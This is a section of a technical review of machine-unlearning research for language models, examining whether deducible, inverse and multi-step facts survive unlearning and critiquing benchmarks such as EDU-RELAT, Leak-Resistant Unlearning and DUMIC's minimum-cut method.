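
### The Harry Potter method and the effect of size

The Harry Potter method did badly for a mathematical reason. In this version, it uses the copy trained on the target to score each possible next word as

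$$P_{\text{original}} - \alpha \max(P_{\text{overfit}} - P_{\text{original}},\, 0).$$

If the copy does not make a word more likely, the second term is zero and the word keeps its original score, however large $\alpha$ is. Wu and colleagues raised $\alpha$ to 100 million and recall still stopped at a low level. There is no obvious reason why a copy that has learned to answer "Child" would make "Mother" more likely when the question is reversed, so the method may never affect the inverse.

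The other three methods kept more accuracy on the two Llama models than on GPT2-XL and Phi-1.5. Wu and colleagues suggest that larger models capture the connections between facts better, which would help forgetting spread to the right facts. The evidence for this is thin. At an accuracy of 0.8, the recall of task vectors was no better on the Llama models (0.58 and 0.48) than on the smaller ones (0.61 and 0.49). The models also come from different families with different training data, and the learning rate for gradient ascent and NPO was twice as high on the small ones. Each training step might also do less collateral damage to a large model.

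### How far the rules can be trusted

Whether a fact counts as deeply unlearned depends on the list of rules, and two of the printed rules look wrong. One is (A, child, C) ∧ (B, wife, C) → (A, child, B). If A's child is C and B's wife is C, then B is A's son-in-law, but the rule makes him A's child. The other rule uses "husband" and makes the same mistake with daughters-in-law. Both are probably misprints for rules about the children of one's spouse, because the printed list is supposed to be complete for "child" but lacks the husband-and-father rule from the Camila example. If the researchers used the rules as printed, some minimal sets would include facts irrelevant to the target.

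Even the correct rules don't hold for every family. The husband-and-father rule is false for a stepmother, and the rules about brothers and sisters fail for half-siblings. For real people, many of these deductions would be good guesses rather than certainties.

The rules also leave out evidence that a person would use. In EDU-RELAT, people normally have their father's surname, and most children were born in the same state as a parent. Suppose the model forgets $\{t, m, f\}$ and keeps the fact that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross. The target is then deeply unlearned by the definition, but the name Wyatt Ross still suggests whose son he is. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* handles such uncertain knowledge by attaching a confidence level to each fact.

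### How the model learned the facts

EDU-RELAT presents each fact in a separate question. Ordinary text is more likely to combine the target and both premises in one sentence, such as "Camila Flores and her husband Xavier Ross have a son called Wyatt." In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) tested how much this affects unlearning. They fine-tuned models of 2 to 7 billion parameters on TOFU and on the 862 facts in Eval-DU, which also describes 100 invented people. They varied the wording and grouping of the facts, then unlearned some of them with gradient ascent or task vectors.

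Single facts were significantly harder to remove when they shared a paragraph with facts the model had to keep. Removing them was easier when each fact in the paragraph had its own sentence, and the trade-off between forgetting and retaining was easier still to manage when the forget set consisted of whole paragraphs. Facts the model had learned from three different wordings were harder to remove than facts it had learned from one, but unlearning worked better overall when the retained facts also came in three wordings.

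This study measured only whether the target facts were gone, not whether anyone could still deduce them. But it suggests that the minimal sets would be harder to remove from a model trained on normal biographies. Removing a set such as $\{t, m, f\}$ takes one fact out of Camila's biography and two out of Wyatt's, and leaves the rest of both.

Facts taught by fine-tuning may also be a poor model of facts learned in pretraining. Deeb and Roger's retraining attack recovered most of the pretrained facts that unlearning had supposedly removed. But it recovered none of the randomly generated birthdays that a model had learned in fine-tuning, according to a correction to *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*. The correction suggests that synthetic facts like these may be unreliable for studying unlearning. It's unclear which way this would bias the results on deep unlearning.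 If fine-tuned facts are easier to erase, the failures in EDU-RELAT are more serious than they first appeared. But models may also store fine-tuned facts in a more isolated form, in which case forgetting one would affect related facts less than it would for pretrained facts.

### Whether a deducible fact is a remembered one

Under the retraining standard, deep unlearning is too strict, because a fact that somebody could deduce is not necessarily a fact the model has memorized. A model trained on who Wyatt's father is and whom Camila married, but never on any statement that Wyatt is Camila's child, would fail the test for deep unlearning even though it had nothing to unlearn.

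Wu and colleagues answer that an adversary who extracts the two premises from the model can deduce the target. This argument is about protection and does not depend on what the model remembers. It works best when the premises are hard to find elsewhere. If Camila's marriage is a matter of public record, removing it from the model protects her very little.

The definition is also too weak for the adversary argument, because it covers only people who know nothing beyond what the model tells them. Suppose the model has forgotten $\{t, m, h\}$, so that the target no longer follows from its own knowledge. Someone who has seen the wedding announcement can still ask the model who Wyatt's father is and deduce the target. To prevent this, the developer would also have to remove the father fact, and a well-informed adversary might need only some other fact that the model still has.

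To hide that Camila is Wyatt's mother, the model must also forget either Xavier's marriage or his fatherhood, and Xavier may not have asked for that. The definition treats the two minimal sets as equally good, so a developer would have to choose between them on other grounds, such as which fact is more sensitive or which one more users need.

The objection is weaker for models that reason before they answer. If asked who Camila's children are, such a model might recall her husband, recall that he is Wyatt's father, and reply "Wyatt". No adversary is involved, and for Camila the result is the same as if the model had never forgotten. Wu and colleagues did not test for this, because they applied the rules themselves instead of asking the models to combine facts. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to choose which supporting facts to remove, and reports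 that targets can still be reliably inferred through multi-step reasoning when unlearning leaves those facts in place. If a model can deduce a fact for any user who asks, a developer who promised to remove that fact has not kept the promise, even if the model does not store it separately.

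## Testing longer chains of reasoning

People infer facts in more ways than a list of 48 rules can cover. If unlearning removes the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano but leaves the facts that it has a crater at the summit and that volcanic activity forms craters, anyone can infer the removed fact. Other clues only make a fact likely. For example, someone who attends a company's board meetings and signs its executive decisions may well be its chief executive. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025), the source of both examples, replaces the fixed rules with a second language model that judges whether the target fact follows from what the first model retains.

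### Mapping what a model still knows

Wei and colleagues treat a model's knowledge as a graph of triples, each with a confidence. To map the graph around a target triple, they start from its head and take candidate names and relations from YAGO3-10, a public collection of more than a million triples. For each candidate triple, they ask the unlearned model whether the relation holds, and it can answer "Yes", "No" or "Unknown". When the model accepts a triple, they repeat the process from that triple's tail, following paths of up to three facts. They then keep only the triples on paths from the target's head to its tail.

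They measure confidence by the entropy of the three answer probabilities,

$$H = -\sum_{i} p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

which is 0 when the model is certain and about 1.58 when it finds all three answers equally likely. A triple enters the graph if "Yes" is the most likely answer and the entropy is at most 1. At that limit, the probability of "Yes" is somewhere between 0.50 and 0.77, so the graph includes fairly weak beliefs. When the researchers made the limit stricter, measured forgetting went up, which means that the less certain facts had been helping the judge.

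A model's raw probabilities are often a poor guide to its accuracy. Wei and colleagues corrected them with temperature scaling, which divides the model's scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. They checked the result on 370 true and 370 false triples. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.475 to 0.031 for LLaMA-3 8B and from 0.083 to 0.067 for Qwen2.5 7B.

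The search runs only from head to tail, so it misses the inverse. For the Curie triple, the researchers would ask about links that lead from Marie Curie to Warsaw, but never about a link from Warsaw to Marie Curie. The search can also miss longer chains. For example, Camila's husband is Xavier and Wyatt's father is Xavier, but a path from Camila to Wyatt can't use the second fact as stated, because that fact starts from Wyatt. The search would find this chain only if the model's answers also supported the reversed fact, that Xavier's child is Wyatt. Because the search can miss these links, it may make forgetting look more complete than it is.

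### The judge

The judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, receives the target, the graph and the entropy of each triple, and gives a score from 0 (no logical path to the target) to 5 (strong support). A score of 3 or more means that somebody could reasonably infer the target. In one example from the instructions, the target is that Einstein lived in the United States, and the graph contains the facts that he worked at Princeton University, that the university is in New Jersey, and that New Jersey is part of the United States. According to the instructions, this reasoning is sound, since people usually live where they work, but the chain scores only 3 because of the model's uncertainty about the first fact.

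If $G_e$ is the graph for target $e$ before unlearning, $G_e^{\mathcal{A}}$ is the graph afterwards and $f$ is the judge's score, the effectiveness of a method is the average relative fall in the score:

$$\mathrm{UES} = \mathbb{E}_{e}\left[\frac{f(G_e, e) - f(G_e^{\mathcal{A}}, e)}{f(G_e, e)}\right].$$

To compare with ordinary testing, Wei and colleagues calculate the same number when the judge sees only the target and the model's confidence in it.

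A judge like o4-mini was trained on text about many of the same people and places, so it may fill a gap in the graph from memory. The researchers instructed it to use only the supplied facts. They read its written reasoning on 50 targets and found no outside knowledge, although written reasoning may not reveal everything that influenced a score. They also removed facts at random from these 50 graphs and found that the judge's scores correlated strongly with those of three PhD students. This is better evidence, because a judge that relied on memory would have kept giving high scores after the supporting facts were removed.

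One published case leaves room for doubt. After unlearning, a model no longer confidently affirmed that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place, an office complex in Toronto. The judge could still infer this because the model affirmed that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place. But an architecture firm known for a property company didn't necessarily design every building the company owns. If the judge could already identify the architect of Brookfield Place, it might rate the chain as more convincing than it is. Replacing all the names with codes ("Firm 4 is known for Company 9") would be a simple way to rule this out.

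The students also made mistakes. In one graph of 47 triples, they overlooked the target, even though it was in the graph, and gave it 0, while the judge gave it 5. Another target was that Mooresville is in Iredell County, North Carolina. The students gave it 4, based on a chain in which Mooresville is in Mecklenburg County, Mecklenburg County is in Pineville, and Pineville is in Iredell County. The judge missed this chain and gave it 1. But the chain makes no sense, because Pineville is a small town inside Mecklenburg County. The evaluation treats as fact whatever the model accepts, so a chain of false statements that leads to the correct answer counts as surviving knowledge.

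### How much ordinary tests overstated forgetting

Wei and colleagues chose 200 facts that each model knew and applied five unlearning methods, including gradient ascent and NPO. The third method, random labels, trains the model on random words in place of the right answer. NegGrad+ combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on other facts. SCRUB pushes the model's predictions away from the original ones on the forget set while holding them close on the retain set. They ran each method both on all the weights and with LoRA, and with the targets written both as plain sentences and as questions in the same format as the test. With two models, that makes 40 runs. A selection follows. Locality is the share of 2,000 neighbouring facts on which the model gave the same answer as before unlearning.

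| Model and method | Format | UES, target alone | UES, with supporting facts | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, NegGrad+, all weights | Sentences | 0.702 | 0.534 | 0.848 |
| Qwen, NPO, LoRA | Sentences | 0.389 | 0.244 | 0.943 |
| LLaMA, SCRUB, LoRA | Sentences | 0.211 | 0.033 | 0.997 |
| LLaMA, NPO, LoRA | Questions | 0.690 | 0.585 | 0.936 |
| LLaMA, SCRUB, all weights | Questions | 0.959 | 0.658 | 0.145 |
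| Qwen, SCRUB, all weights | Questions | 0.963 | 0.941 | 0.607 |

The score was lower with supporting facts in all 40 runs, as the design almost guarantees, because extra evidence can hardly make a target harder to infer. The size of the drop is more informative. It was over 30 per cent in 27 runs, but many of the largest percentage drops were from scores close to zero, where unlearning had done little by either measure. In absolute terms, the drop averaged about 0.09 on a scale where 1 is complete forgetting, and the largest was 0.30. Ordinary tests therefore overstated forgetting consistently, though usually by a modest amount. The low scores overall are at least as striking, since none of the runs with locality of at least 0.8 scored above 0.585 with supporting facts.

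Some of the drop comes from near-synonyms rather than longer reasoning. One model stopped accepting that the game designer Robyn Miller "works at" the company Cyan Worlds but still accepted that Miller "edited" Cyan Worlds. The judge counted this as enough to show that the model still knew the original fact. A good paraphrase test might have caught this.

In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues built a reference graph from the Harry Potter books and used the judge only to decide whether the facts on each path together support the target. The set of paths stays the same before and after unlearning, so the judge's verdict on a target cannot change. They replaced the yes/no questions with multiple-choice questions that have four answers and an "Unknown" option. They also added missing inverse relations to the graph, which makes it possible to follow chains like the one from Camila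 to Wyatt.

The researchers score each path by its weakest fact. A path counts as fully broken if the model gets any of its facts wrong, and otherwise the score is the relative fall in the model's confidence in the least certain fact. When they applied gradient ascent to 100 targets alone, the average score was 0.799 on Qwen3.5-27B and 0.552 on Gemma4-31B. Even the higher score can leave a target inferable, because the Qwen targets had about 32 supporting paths each. If each path is either intact or broken, a score of 0.8 leaves about six intact paths per target, and one is enough to infer the fact.

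### Six kinds of reasoning

In both of these evaluations, the tested model answers questions about single facts and something else does the reasoning. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, published in August, instead ask the unlearned model to do the reasoning itself. Their main requirement is *path consistency*, meaning that forgotten knowledge should stay out of reach whatever line of reasoning a question calls for. They argue that existing benchmarks, GONE among them, test only one kind of multi-step question. Their own benchmark has six, named after rules of logic:

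| Type | Example | Runs backwards from a consequence? |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical syllogism | Curie was born in Warsaw, and Warsaw is in Poland, so she was born in Poland. | No |
| Modus ponens | Every Quidditch Seeker has to catch the Snitch, and Harry Potter is a Seeker, so he has to catch it. | No |
| Leibniz's law | Maria Skłodowska is Marie Curie, so Maria Skłodowska was born in Warsaw. | No |
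| Conjunctive composition | Marie Curie and Alfred Tarski have a birthplace in common, Warsaw. | No |
| Disjunctive syllogism | The Minister is Fudge or Scrimgeour, and it isn't Scrimgeour, so it is Fudge. | No |
| Modus tollens | Everyone born in Warsaw was born in Poland, and Einstein was not born in Poland, so he was not born in Warsaw. | Yes |

Modus tollens works backwards to the conclusion that something is false, while an inverse question asks for the head of a true fact. A model could pass all six types and still name Marie Curie when asked which famous physicist was born in Warsaw.

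Qian and colleagues built the questions from the Wikidata facts in MQuAKE and from the Harry Potter books. They paired facts that fit each type and had GPT-4o write a question that leaves out the connecting fact. For example, Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, and France is in Europe, so the question asks on which continent he held citizenship, without mentioning France. A second model then broke each question into steps to check that it still needed both facts, and a third model checked that it had only one right answer. The MQuAKE part has 500 questions of each type. Three graduates rated 50 questions of each type, with average quality scores of 98.4 out of 100 for MQuAKE and 99.2 for the books.

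### Scores by reasoning type

*Forget quality* is the share of the model's original accuracy that unlearning removed, as in the adjusted GONE scores. Qian and colleagues tested gradient ascent, NPO, task vectors and three other methods. RMU scrambles the model's internal representation of the forget set, PALU flattens its predictions at the first sensitive words of an answer, and AS (attention shifting) turns its attention away from important words. These are averages over the six methods, in per cent:

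| Question type | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single fact | 42 | 46 | 46 |
| Hypothetical syllogism | 39 | 41 | 47 |
| Modus ponens | 20 | 42 | 45 |
| Leibniz's law | 65 | 38 | 40 |
| Conjunctive composition | 72 | 49 | 38 |
| Disjunctive syllogism | 55 | 35 | 26 |
| Modus tollens | 21 | 45 | 35 |

Simple chains, the type most benchmarks use, were forgotten about as thoroughly as single facts. Modus tollens had the lowest average forget quality over the three models, at 34 per cent, but no type was the hardest to forget on all of them. Disjunctive syllogism always had the lowest or second-lowest score for gradient ascent, NPO and task vectors, but PALU and AS on Llama did well on it and badly on modus tollens and modus ponens. Qian and colleagues conclude that good results on chains do not guarantee good results on other types of reasoning. The results for task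 vectors on Llama support this, with forget quality of 63.5 per cent on chains and 27.6 per cent on modus tollens.

A low score may not always mean that the knowledge survived. In one published modus tollens question, any student of Dumbledore learns advanced magic and "Entity X" won't. The answer, that Entity X is not his student, follows from those premises, so a model could get it right without remembering anything about Dumbledore. If many of the questions are like this, low forget quality on modus tollens partly shows that the model can still reason, and a high score would be a bad sign. Gradient ascent on Llama scored 88.6 per cent on modus tollens questions, and it may have damaged the model's ability to answer as well as its memory.

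Some forget quality scores are negative, which means the model did better after unlearning than before. With AS on Llama, forget quality was −43.9 per cent on modus tollens and −54.8 per cent on modus ponens. Unlearning adds no facts, so the method must have changed how the model answers such questions. A change like this could also make the model do worse, which would look like forgetting.

Qian and colleagues also tested whether existing attacks could recover forgotten answers, and they often could.

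### Failed reasoning or forgetting

A model can get a multi-step question wrong because it has lost one of the facts, or because it has all of them but fails to combine them. Even before unlearning, the three models in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* answered 82 to 85 per cent of single-fact questions but only 61 to 66 per cent of multi-step ones.

Wei and colleagues avoid the problem by never asking the tested model to combine facts, but a model's failure to follow instructions can still make a fact look forgotten. After unlearning on test-style questions, some models stopped choosing among "Yes", "No" and "Unknown". When this happens, the fact is left out of the graph even if the model still has it. The researchers recorded such replies separately when they measured locality, so readers can at least see where this happened.

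The relative score used by Qian and colleagues corrects for poor reasoning before unlearning, but not for reasoning that gets worse during it. To check for this, they ran the unlearned models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. In the MQuAKE experiments on Llama, RMU kept 99.2 per cent of the original score and PALU only 49.9 per cent. Some of PALU's apparent forgetting on multi-step questions may therefore be lost reasoning ability. It is hard to say how much, because the overall scores and the scores by type must come from different data or different runs. PALU's overall forget quality in that comparison was 93.0 per cent, higher than any of its scores by type on the same model.

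Shah, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unlearning Mirage*, used a stricter control and kept only questions that the model could answer before unlearning. They tested Llama-3.1 8B on the famous people from RWKU, where the aim is to forget everything about a person. A one-step question asks who wrote *The Shining*. A two-step question asks who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance, so the model has to get from a detail to the forgotten person. These are the average results for twelve unlearning methods:

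| Steps | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Share that survived (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 98.6 | 20.1 | 20 |
| Two | 97.2 | 27.0 | 28 |
| Three | 84.1 | 33.9 | 40 |

More knowledge survived when the chain was longer. Poor reasoning would produce the opposite pattern, so the leak is real even if some of the wrong answers are reasoning failures. The filter evidently didn't remove all such failures, since accuracy before unlearning wasn't always 100 per cent. Shah and colleagues also showed the models examples of two-step questions worked through one step at a time. This should have helped if the models had kept the facts but failed to combine them, but average accuracy stayed at 26.9 per cent.

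To explain the pattern, the researchers applied Patchscopes, a tool that translates a model's internal states into words, to the original model. For the one-step question about *The Shining*, the answer formed mostly in the middle layers. For the two-step question, the book appeared in layers 1 to 11 and the author in layers 12 to 32. The researchers suggest that unlearning mainly disrupts the route used for one-step questions and leaves the later route, used for two-step questions, intact. This evidence is indirect because it comes from the model before unlearning. Tracing the same two questions through an unlearned model would test the explanation.

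None of these controls shows which explanation is right for a particular wrong answer. One way to find out would be to put the missing fact in the prompt. Suppose an unlearned model cannot name the continent where Louis Joseph held citizenship. If it answers correctly once told that he was a French citizen, it can do the reasoning and the problem was access to that fact. If it still fails, the question is a poor test of whether the model has forgotten his citizenship.

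### Shortcuts and guesses

A model can also answer a multi-step question correctly without working through the steps. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The intended steps are that she was born in 1984 and that Los Angeles hosted the Games that year. But a model might answer "the United States" just because that country often appears near her name in its training text. Such shortcuts are common. According to a survey, *Opening the Black Box* (2026), removing direct shortcuts of this kind cut models' performance to roughly a third in one set of tests.

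Whether a shortcut matters for unlearning depends on what the question asks for. In the test by Shah and colleagues, the answer is the forgotten person, so a model that connects Jack Torrance directly with Stephen King, without using *The Shining*, has still named the author it was supposed to forget. The shortcut would undermine only the claim that longer reasoning caused the leak, and it might explain why the two-step questions produced more leaks.

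The answer to the Louis Joseph question, "Europe", follows from the forgotten fact that he was a French citizen but doesn't reveal it, and it is an easy guess for somebody with a French name. Qian and colleagues check that each question requires both facts in principle, but a model can still guess. Their relative score doesn't correct for guesses either. If a model could guess 20 per cent of the answers without knowing the facts, and its accuracy before unlearning was 65 per cent, complete forgetting would produce a forget quality of only 69 per cent. A retrained reference would show how many answers a model can guess.

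Another option is to score the steps as well as the answer. *PokeMQA* (2023), a study of knowledge editing, counts a multi-step answer as correct only if the model also states every intermediate answer correctly. For Louis Joseph, the model would have to write "France" before "Europe", which would show directly that it retains the fact it was meant to forget. The measure works only with models that write out their steps. It is also too strict when the final answer is what the model was meant to forget, because a model that reaches "Stephen King" through a wrong intermediate answer would be counted as having forgotten him.

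## Methods that remove more than one direction

NEDS and PERMU train only on forward questions, and BIRD stores its change only under the head. If a model stores the two directions of a fact separately, the obvious remedy is to train against both. For example, a forget set that contains "Where was Marie Curie born?" would also include "Who was born in Warsaw?", with "Marie Curie" as the answer to unlearn.

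### Adding the inverse question

Automatically writing such questions requires a list that pairs each relation with its inverse. This is easy for "capital" and "capital of", but other relations, such as "mother", have no exact counterpart.

The main risk comes from many-to-one relations. In the toy memory with separate terms, suppose that the vector $t$ for Warsaw leads to three people:

$$Wt = h_1 + h_2 + h_3.$$

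Subtracting $h_1 t^\top$ removes Marie Curie from the answer and leaves Alfred Tarski and Benoit Mandelbrot. Training the model to refuse the question is more like setting $Wt$ to zero, which removes all three. Gradient ascent on the name "Marie Curie" is closer to the first operation, but the representations of names overlap in a real network, and gradient ascent has no natural stopping point. A more specific question ("Which winner of two Nobel Prizes was born in Warsaw?") would better protect the other two answers, but the training might damage what the model knows about the prizes.

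A developer could add other facts about Warsaw to the retain set, including facts about other people born there. The test would also need questions about these facts, because the retain questions that Dahal and colleagues use all concern the head of the forgotten triple and would not detect damage to the model's knowledge of the tail.

### Two forget sets for the Challenger disaster

Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) come close to directly comparing one-way and two-way forget sets in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*. They made Llama-3.2-3B forget 25 facts about the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster. One forget set contained only direct questions, such as how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart. The other also contained reverse questions, such as which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. They tested the model on new rewordings of both kinds of question and counted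 a fact as remembered if the model answered any rewording correctly.

In the table, the direct and reverse columns give the percentage of facts the model could still recall. The last two columns give its accuracy on questions it should still answer. GradDiff combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on a retain set, PDU treats unlearning as a constrained optimisation problem, and JensUn and JensUn++ train the model to refuse.

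| Method | Direct, one-way set | Direct, two-way set | Reverse, one-way set | Reverse, two-way set | Retained, one-way set | Retained, two-way set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 92 | 92 | 100 | 100 | 51.1 | 51.1 |
| GradDiff | 0 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 23.8 | 45.2 |
| NPO | 16 | 8 | 92 | 0 | 40.8 | 39.8 |
| PDU | 12 | 12 | 92 | 24 | 39.5 | 46.8 |
| RMU | 4 | 8 | 100 | 96 | 46.9 | 49.8 |
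| JensUn | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 45.7 | 49.1 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 47.1 | 50.5 |

With the one-way set, NPO removed most direct answers and left nearly all the reverse ones. Because both columns cover the same 25 facts, at least 17 facts must have lost their direct answer and kept their reverse answer. With the two-way set, NPO removed all the reverse answers with almost no additional damage to retained knowledge, even though reverse questions made up only a sixth of the forget examples.

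The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the two-way runs also used a broader retain set, with questions about the shuttle's other flights and questions worded like those in the forget set. Peleg and colleagues tried leaving out parts of this retain set, but they did not report a run that left out only the reverse questions. Second, the reverse questions all point to the same topic, so a model could answer many of them by recognising a shuttle disaster, without recalling the particular fact, and could learn to fail them all by avoiding one name. Twenty-five unrelated facts with 25 different heads would be a harder test.

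RMU's results show that unlearning can depend on the exact written form of the head's name. After training on the one-way set, the model reacted to every "Challenger" with a capital C, even in unrelated questions, but not to "challenger" in lower case. The reverse questions don't contain the name, and the model could still answer all of them. Adding reverse questions to the forget set hardly helped. A higher learning rate reduced the reverse score to 76 per cent, but accuracy on retained questions fell to 18.8 per cent.

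JensUn++ was the most thorough method. In half of its training examples the model refuses at once, and in the rest it refuses after writing the first part of the old answer. Without these delayed refusals, 16 per cent of the reverse answers survived even though the training loss was almost zero. When the researchers had Llama forget four topics in turn, JensUn++ left no reverse answers and produced no gibberish, while NPO left 20 per cent and produced gibberish on a quarter of the forget questions. But 4 per cent of the Challenger model's reverse answers came back when the researchers retrained it on retain questions alone, so JensUn++ had not removed every trace.

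### Adding supporting facts

A developer can also unlearn facts that imply the target. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *UIPE* with 12 invented people. For each of 120 private facts, such as a patient's diabetes, they wrote a second fact that points to it, such as his regular insulin injections. They taught Llama-2-7B all the facts, then used gradient ascent to unlearn either the targets alone or both groups. Including the second group made the model forget the targets considerably better, with similar general ability. But that forget set was twice as large, so part of the gain may come from more unlearning.

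Wang, Zhang and colleagues consider a complete list of related facts infeasible for a real model, and they propose a method that doesn't need one. It takes the weight change $v$ from ordinary unlearning and goes further in the same direction:

$$\theta_{\text{UIPE}} = \theta_{\text{before}} + (1 + \alpha)\,v.$$

The more closely a related fact's gradient aligns with the target's, the more the extra step affects that fact. Such alignment is plausible for diabetes and insulin, but less so for a fact and its inverse. In the simplified next-word model, where a fact and its inverse occupy different rows of a matrix, their gradients are at right angles, so the extra step would not affect the inverse at any value of $\alpha$. The researchers did not test inverse questions.

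### Searching for paths and cutting them

In September 2026, *Making LLMs Truly Forget* introduced DUMIC, a framework by Wang, Niu and colleagues designed to find supporting facts without a list of rules. Its three steps are search, select and sever. In one of their examples, the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings also follows from who their parents are.

The search starts from Ron. The researchers prompt the model for facts about him and note the names in its reply. They then use the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates internal states into words, to add names that are active in the model's middle layers but missing from the reply. For each name, they ask the model whether a relation connects it to Ron, then repeat the process from that name. At the last permitted step, they check only for a direct link to Ginny, which saves much computation. Across 100 targets, using the lens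 raised the number of usable paths from 828 to 1,376 on Gemma4-31B and from 2,218 to 2,618 on Qwen3.5-27B.

A connection between two names doesn't always support the target, so a language model judges whether the facts on each path jointly imply it. The researchers also drop facts that the tested model doesn't know with enough confidence. They merge the remaining paths into a graph and look for a *minimum cut*, the cheapest set of facts whose removal leaves no path from head to tail:

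$$C^* \in \arg\min_{C \in \mathcal{K}} \sum_{t \in C} u(t).$$

Here $\mathcal{K}$ contains every set of facts that cuts all the paths, and $u(t)$ is the model's confidence in fact $t$.

Suppose one path goes from Ron to his father Arthur (confidence 0.6), then to Ginny (0.8). Another goes from Ron to his brother Fred (0.9), then to Arthur (0.5), then to Ginny through the same link. Removing the weakest fact on each path would remove facts with a total confidence of 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. Removing the link between Arthur and Ginny breaks both paths and removes only 0.8, so the method selects that fact.

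Computers can find minimum cuts quickly, whereas finding the best set in Wu and colleagues' more general setting can be NP-hard. However, merging paths to simplify the problem can create new routes that the judge never assessed. The cut has to break those as well, so it may remove more than necessary. Confidence is also a rough measure of a fact's value, since a model may assign high confidence to a trivial fact, and the formula does not account for whether a fact is private.

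The final step adds the selected facts to the targets and applies an existing unlearning method to all of them. For 100 targets, the forget set had 236 facts on Qwen and 232 on Gemma. Removing every fact in the supporting graphs would have raised these totals to 616 and 639.

The procedure doesn't explicitly add the inverse of the target. The search accepts only paths that meet a minimum length. If that minimum is two facts, the search will never return an inverse that implies the target by itself, so a developer would need to add the inverse question separately.

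### Testing the cut

To test the result, the researchers used their reference graph of the Harry Potter novels, which the search had not used. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had extracted its 4,122 triples about 1,862 characters and things. For each tested model, they kept only the facts for which its confidence was high enough. They chose as targets the 100 of these facts with the most supporting paths.

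As in the earlier results for targets alone, a path scores 1 if the model gets any of its facts wrong. Otherwise the score of path $P$ depends on its weakest fact, because a deduction needs every fact on the path:

$$s(P) = 1 - \frac{\min_{t \in P} u_{\text{after}}(t)}{\min_{t \in P} u_{\text{before}}(t)}.$$

The final score averages over the paths for each target and then over targets.

Using the weakest fact's confidence for the whole path can make long paths look stronger than they are. Three independent facts, each with confidence 0.7, give a path confidence of 0.7, although the chance that all three are right is 0.34. The rule also misses some partial forgetting. If one of a path's two confidences falls from 0.9 to 0.65 while the other stays at 0.6, the path's score is zero.

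These are some of the results. Locality is again the share of answers about neighbouring facts that stay unchanged. Here, the neighbouring facts are 30 facts near each target that are not part of its supporting graph.

| Model and method | Score, target alone | Score, minimum cut | Score, whole graph | Locality, target alone | Locality, minimum cut | Locality, whole graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
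| Qwen, gradient ascent | 0.799 | 0.926 | 0.963 | 0.885 | 0.745 | 0.707 |
| Qwen, NPO with retain training | 0.555 | 0.883 | 0.947 | 0.948 | 0.891 | 0.613 |
| Gemma, gradient ascent | 0.552 | 0.690 | 1.000 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.000 |
| Gemma, NPO with retain training | 0.387 | 0.583 | 0.999 | 0.926 | 0.844 | 0.196 |

Removing the minimum cut scored higher than removing the target alone with all five unlearning methods on both models, and it usually kept more neighbouring knowledge than removing the whole graph. Gradient ascent broke Gemma, reducing both locality and reasoning to zero. It got a perfect score because a model that gets every question wrong also breaks every path.

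On Qwen, gradient ascent with the minimum cut still changed a quarter of the neighbouring answers, compared with 11.5 per cent when only the target was unlearned. Some of the improvement came from the larger forget set. When the researchers enlarged the target-only set to 236 examples, its score rose from 0.799 to 0.871, more than half of the way to the minimum cut's 0.926, and its locality was 0.857. Across the five methods, this enlargement accounted for a third to three quarters of the gain. The choice of facts therefore helps, but less than the main comparison suggests.

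Even a score of 0.926 doesn't mean that the targets can't be recovered. The estimate that gave six intact paths per target at a score of 0.8 gives roughly two at 0.926, and one is enough to recover the target. For gradient ascent on Gemma, it gives about nine. Wang, Niu and colleagues define deep unlearning as weakening every path below a threshold, but they report only average scores, not how many targets met that definition.

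The result also depends heavily on the unlearning method. With LoRA on Qwen, the minimum cut raised the score for gradient ascent from 0.109 to 0.789. For NPO with retain training, the score rose from −0.377 to −0.051 but stayed negative, which means the model was on balance more confident in the supporting paths than before unlearning.

### Editing a fact from both sides

Diffusion language models appear to need separate treatment for the inverse, even though they fill in blanks using the words on both sides. In an October 2026 study, Guo and colleagues found that a forward edit left these models' answers to open reverse questions almost unchanged. They also traced how LLaDA-8B looks up a fact by adapting the restoration method of Meng and colleagues, hiding the names instead of adding noise.

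In the first attention layer, the model mixes the wording of the relation into its representation of whichever name is visible. The next few feed-forward layers use this mixture as a key to look up the fact. The key forms at "Paris" in "Paris is the capital of [blank]" and at "England" in "[blank] is the capital of England". The model can process both sentences, but it mostly can't use the second key to retrieve a fact stored under the first.

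Their remedy, Multi-View Edit, takes a single statement and creates many partly hidden versions of it. The forward versions hide "England", and some also hide 40 or 70 per cent of the relation's words or add text around the statement. The reverse versions hide "Paris" instead. For each direction, the method looks for one value $z$ that makes the hidden name $a$ likely in all the versions $x_v$:

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \frac{1}{|\mathcal{V}|} \sum_{v \in \mathcal{V}} -\log p_z(a \mid x_v) + \text{a penalty on large changes}.$$

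It stores this value under the average of the keys from the same versions, so using more versions doesn't add more stored facts.

On LLaDA, adding the second direction with a single reverse key lowered success on paraphrases of the forward statement from 73 to 65 per cent, though averaging over many versions raised it to 85. Prompts about other subjects activated only about 3 per cent of an edit, but they don't test whether a reverse key under "England" disturbs other facts about England, which is the main worry for many-to-one relations.

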